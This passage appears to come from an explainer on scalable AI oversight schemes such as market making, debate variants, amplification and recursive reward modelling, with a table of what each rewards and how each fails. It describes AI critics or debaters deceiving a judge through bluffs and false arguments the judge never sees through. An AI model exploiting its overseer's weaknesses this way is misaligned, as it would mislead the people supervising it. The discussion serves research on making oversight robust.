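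Suppose the prediction gives the 1921 date a 95% chance of ending up as the judge's view, and the critic produces an encyclopaedia entry that cuts this to 2%, a change of 93 percentage points. If the judge already had doubts and the prediction started at 30%, the same entry would move it by only 28 points (own calculation). A fact-checked critic with a flat reward would get the same reward in both cases. Market making gives the critic more reason to find errors the judge wouldn't have suspected.

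It also discourages some false accusations, because one that the judge will see through after more arguments should barely move a good prediction of the judge's final belief. But the scheme doesn't check accusations against evidence. A false argument that the judge never sees through earns as much as a true one with the same effect, so the critic has the same reason to exploit the judge's weaknesses as in debate.

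### What each scheme rewards

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose among acceptable statements to tell the judge something unrelated to the question. The table compares how each scheme is meant to produce a correct verdict.

| Scheme | What earns reward | Who verifies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
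| Fact-checked critic | Critic: a confirmed error. Proposer: surviving the check | A checker with access to evidence | No source covers the claim, or the checker errs |
| Debate | Either side: winning the judge's verdict | A judge, ideally on one small point | The judge believes a bluff, or nobody can locate the flaw |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Critic: stopping the proposer at a wrong step. Proposer: surviving the challenge | A verifier who consults people about that step | The argument is too long to write out in full |
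| Prover–estimator debate | Proposer: showing that an estimate is wrong. Estimator: giving estimates that hold up | A judge, on the last sub-claim | Correct but fragile arguments lose, and small models failed to learn the game |
| Sensitivity-based debate | Critic: showing that the argument is too fragile, or reaching a false sub-claim. Proposer: surviving both | A judge, on the last sub-claim | Correct but fragile arguments lose, and deep debates need many runs |
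| Amplification | No reward for winning: models learn to match the supervisor's combined answer | The supervisor, with AI assistants | She asks the wrong sub-questions, or all the assistants share an error |
| Recursive reward modelling | The trained system: high predicted ratings | A person, with help from earlier systems | Errors spread from one level to the next |
| Market making | Critic: moving the prediction of the judge's belief. Predictor: being accurate | The judge | The judge never sees through a false argument |
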